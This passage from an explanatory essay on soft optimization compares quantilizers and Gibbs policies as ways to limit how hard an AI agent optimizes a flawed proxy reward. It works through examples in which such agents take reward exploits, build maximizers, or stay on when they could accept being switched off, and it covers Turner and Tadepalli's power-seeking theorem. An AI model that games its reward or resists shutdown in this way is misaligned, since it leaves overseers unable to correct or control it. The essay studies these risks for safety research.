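The bound on the Gibbs policy fails if rewards are unbounded, as they can be with heavy-tailed errors. It also becomes useless if the temperature falls during training, because halving λ squares the bound, exp(R/λ). With R = 10, the bound rises from 7.4 at λ = 5 to 55 at λ = 2.5 and 2,981 at λ = 1.25. If the base policy moves with each update, the bounds multiply, so five updates at λ = 5 allow a factor of 22,026. Neither kind of policy is safe if the base policy is unsafe, whether that base is uniform or a poor imitation of a trusted person.

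### What designers can borrow

The older literature is most useful for planning over many steps, where MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers can behave poorly. Suppose a disaster requires six particular choices in a row, each with a 10% chance under the base policy, so that the base policy causes it once in a million runs. If each choice ranks highest by the proxy, an agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 causes the disaster every time. Quantilizing whole six-step plans with the same q would limit the disaster to at most one run in 100,000, but there may be far too many plans to rank.

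Gibbs policies avoid this problem when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. Following the soft Bellman equation's policy at each step then produces the Gibbs distribution over whole runs. The cap of exp(R/λ), where R is the range of total reward, applies to the whole run, so it doesn't multiply from step to step. The cap can still be very loose in long tasks, where total reward has a wide range.

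Samplers and training methods from soft optimization are also useful. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs wrote in the comments on Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For moderate values of q, such as 0.1, a designer can avoid training by drawing 1,000 plans from a trusted model, ranking them and picking one of the top 100 at random. This becomes too slow when q is tiny.

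KL-regularized training offers a possible solution. Replace the proxy reward with a pass mark, so that an action earns 1 if its proxy score is high enough and 0 otherwise. If the base policy passes with probability q, the Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of each passing action by

exp(1/λ) / (q exp(1/λ) + 1 − q),

which never exceeds 1/q. As λ falls to zero, the policy becomes a quantilizer. In the three-action example with a pass mark of 1, the exploit's probability stays at or below 1% however low the temperature is. However, this holds only for the exact optimum. Real training can collapse onto one of several equally rewarded answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues found, and a collapse onto the exploit would break the cap.

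The theory of reward error also applies to both kinds of policy. Taylor et al. justify quantilizers with a different adversary from Ortega and Lee's. It picks the worst cost function that does not assign much expected cost to the average action. If the proxy overrates actions by k on average under the base policy, then for any policy

expected true utility ≥ expected proxy reward − k × (largest probability ratio).

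In the example, k = 0.001 × 110 = 0.11. For the Gibbs policy at λ = 5, the guaranteed utility is 0.19 − 7.19 × 0.11 = −0.60. The policy achieves exactly this utility, whereas the guarantee from Ortega and Lee's adversary was only −75.

This result supports one of the main arguments for soft optimization, that the reliability of the proxy should determine how hard an agent optimizes. In the example, a quantilizer's guarantee is highest at q = 1, so the designers should not optimize this proxy at all. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the guarantee would peak at 0.90, with q close to 0.1.

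Measuring k is difficult. If the designers check 100 actions from the base policy, they have a 90% chance of missing the exploit and concluding that the proxy is perfect. The proof of optimality is also weaker support than it may seem, because almost any penalty is optimal against some adversary. The proof's relevance depends on whether the adversary's limit matches the errors that real proxies make.

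### Softness for other purposes

The researchers who developed these methods mostly used softness to make equations solvable or learning faster, not to limit optimization, and they often removed it by the end. Todorov made the information cost negligible to find true shortest paths, Fox and colleagues lowered λ as data accumulated, and many users of soft actor-critic deploy only its mean action. For these purposes, a method succeeds if softness helps during solving or training and has little effect on the final reward. Cohen and colleagues likewise distinguish using a KL penalty for stable and efficient training from using it to prevent bad outcomes.

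In free-energy models, softness represents a shortage of resources. Ortega and colleagues call the inverse temperature 1/λ the "degree of rationality". An agent with more time or computing power can make more draws, so its temperature falls and its choices approach those of a maximizer. If the agent's computer becomes ten times faster and the agent uses all the extra speed to search, the cap on harm becomes ten times looser. Taylor et al. point out that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack resources and capabilities, and that this mildness becomes harder to rely on as the systems improve.

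Safety researchers want the limit on optimization to stay in place even when the agent could score higher on its proxy reward without it. The temperature, or q in a quantilizer, should then depend on how much the designers trust the reward and the base policy, not on how much computation the agent has available. This permanently gives up some performance, which a roboticist with a reliable reward would have no reason to accept.

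The fields also differ in what they need to measure. Taylor et al. say it is unclear how to penalize optimizing too hard, because nobody knows how to measure optimization. KL divergence and probability ratios measure how unusual a policy is compared with the base, which isn't the same as how hard it optimizes. If the base policy describes people who go to extremes, an agent that stays close to it will go to extremes too. Taylor et al. suggest testing methods in games like old Atari ones, which have glitches that a clever player could exploit. A mild optimizer should score well without exploiting them.

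### Doubts about quantilizers

Taylor et al. consider finding a suitable base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the base must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. If the base policy solves a task only once in a million attempts, the agent needs q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows harm to be a million times as likely as under the base policy. This limits quantilizers to tasks that the trusted policy already performs reasonably often.

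*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same question of where trusted distributions come from, and warns that raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the three-action example, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected proxy reward from 1.09 to 1.9 but also raises the exploit's probability from 1% to 10%. At q = 0.001 the agent always takes the exploit. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would have an incentive to keep reducing q.

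The bound can also be too weak when ordinary actions have large good and bad effects. Suppose the base policy's actions do 50 units of harm and 51 units of good on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do 500 units of harm, and the bound does not guarantee that the good increases as well. MIRI lists this among the situations where quantilizers perform poorly.

Researchers also disagree about whether mildness would last. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would meet its target very effectively. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. If the base policy would build one once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.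 The protection comes entirely from the base distribution, and for an agent that imitates machine-learning engineers, building a system to maximize a reward would be routine.

### Do soft agents still seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent doesn't need to be a maximizer to favour keeping its options open. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

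An agent that picks outcomes in proportion to exp(utility/λ) follows the same pattern. At λ = 1, its probability of survival is at least 99.3% in four of the six orders and 0.7% in the other two. A satisficer that accepts any utility of at least 3 always survives in two orders and survives half the time in the rest. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for exponential agents at any temperature, satisficers, agents that take the best of k random options, and quantilizers with a uniform base. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for any set of utilities, the agent favours the larger set in at least n times as many orders as it favours the smaller one.

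Raising the temperature can make the tendency more consistent. At λ = 20, the agent is more likely to survive than die in all six orders because its policy is closer to uniform, and a uniform policy survives two-thirds of the time. The theorem is therefore mostly a warning about uniform base policies.

A trusted base policy can remove the tendency to stay on. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off or stay on in either of two ways, with the same six orders of utilities. Its base policy accepts being switched off 98% of the time and chooses each way of staying on 1% of the time. At λ = 5 the agent stays on at most 9.4% of the time in any order, within the cap of 7.39 × 2% = 14.8%. But at λ = 1 it is more likely to stay on than to switch off in four of the six orders, like the maximizer.

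Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its utilities can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable. For example, DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward for collecting items can send it elsewhere. Changing the reward can send algorithms that explore better to other rooms. The theorem doesn't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable, such as the agent with the trusted base at λ = 5, which can't be redirected towards staying on. Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The theorem counts every order of utilities equally, whereas designers choose rewards for particular purposes.
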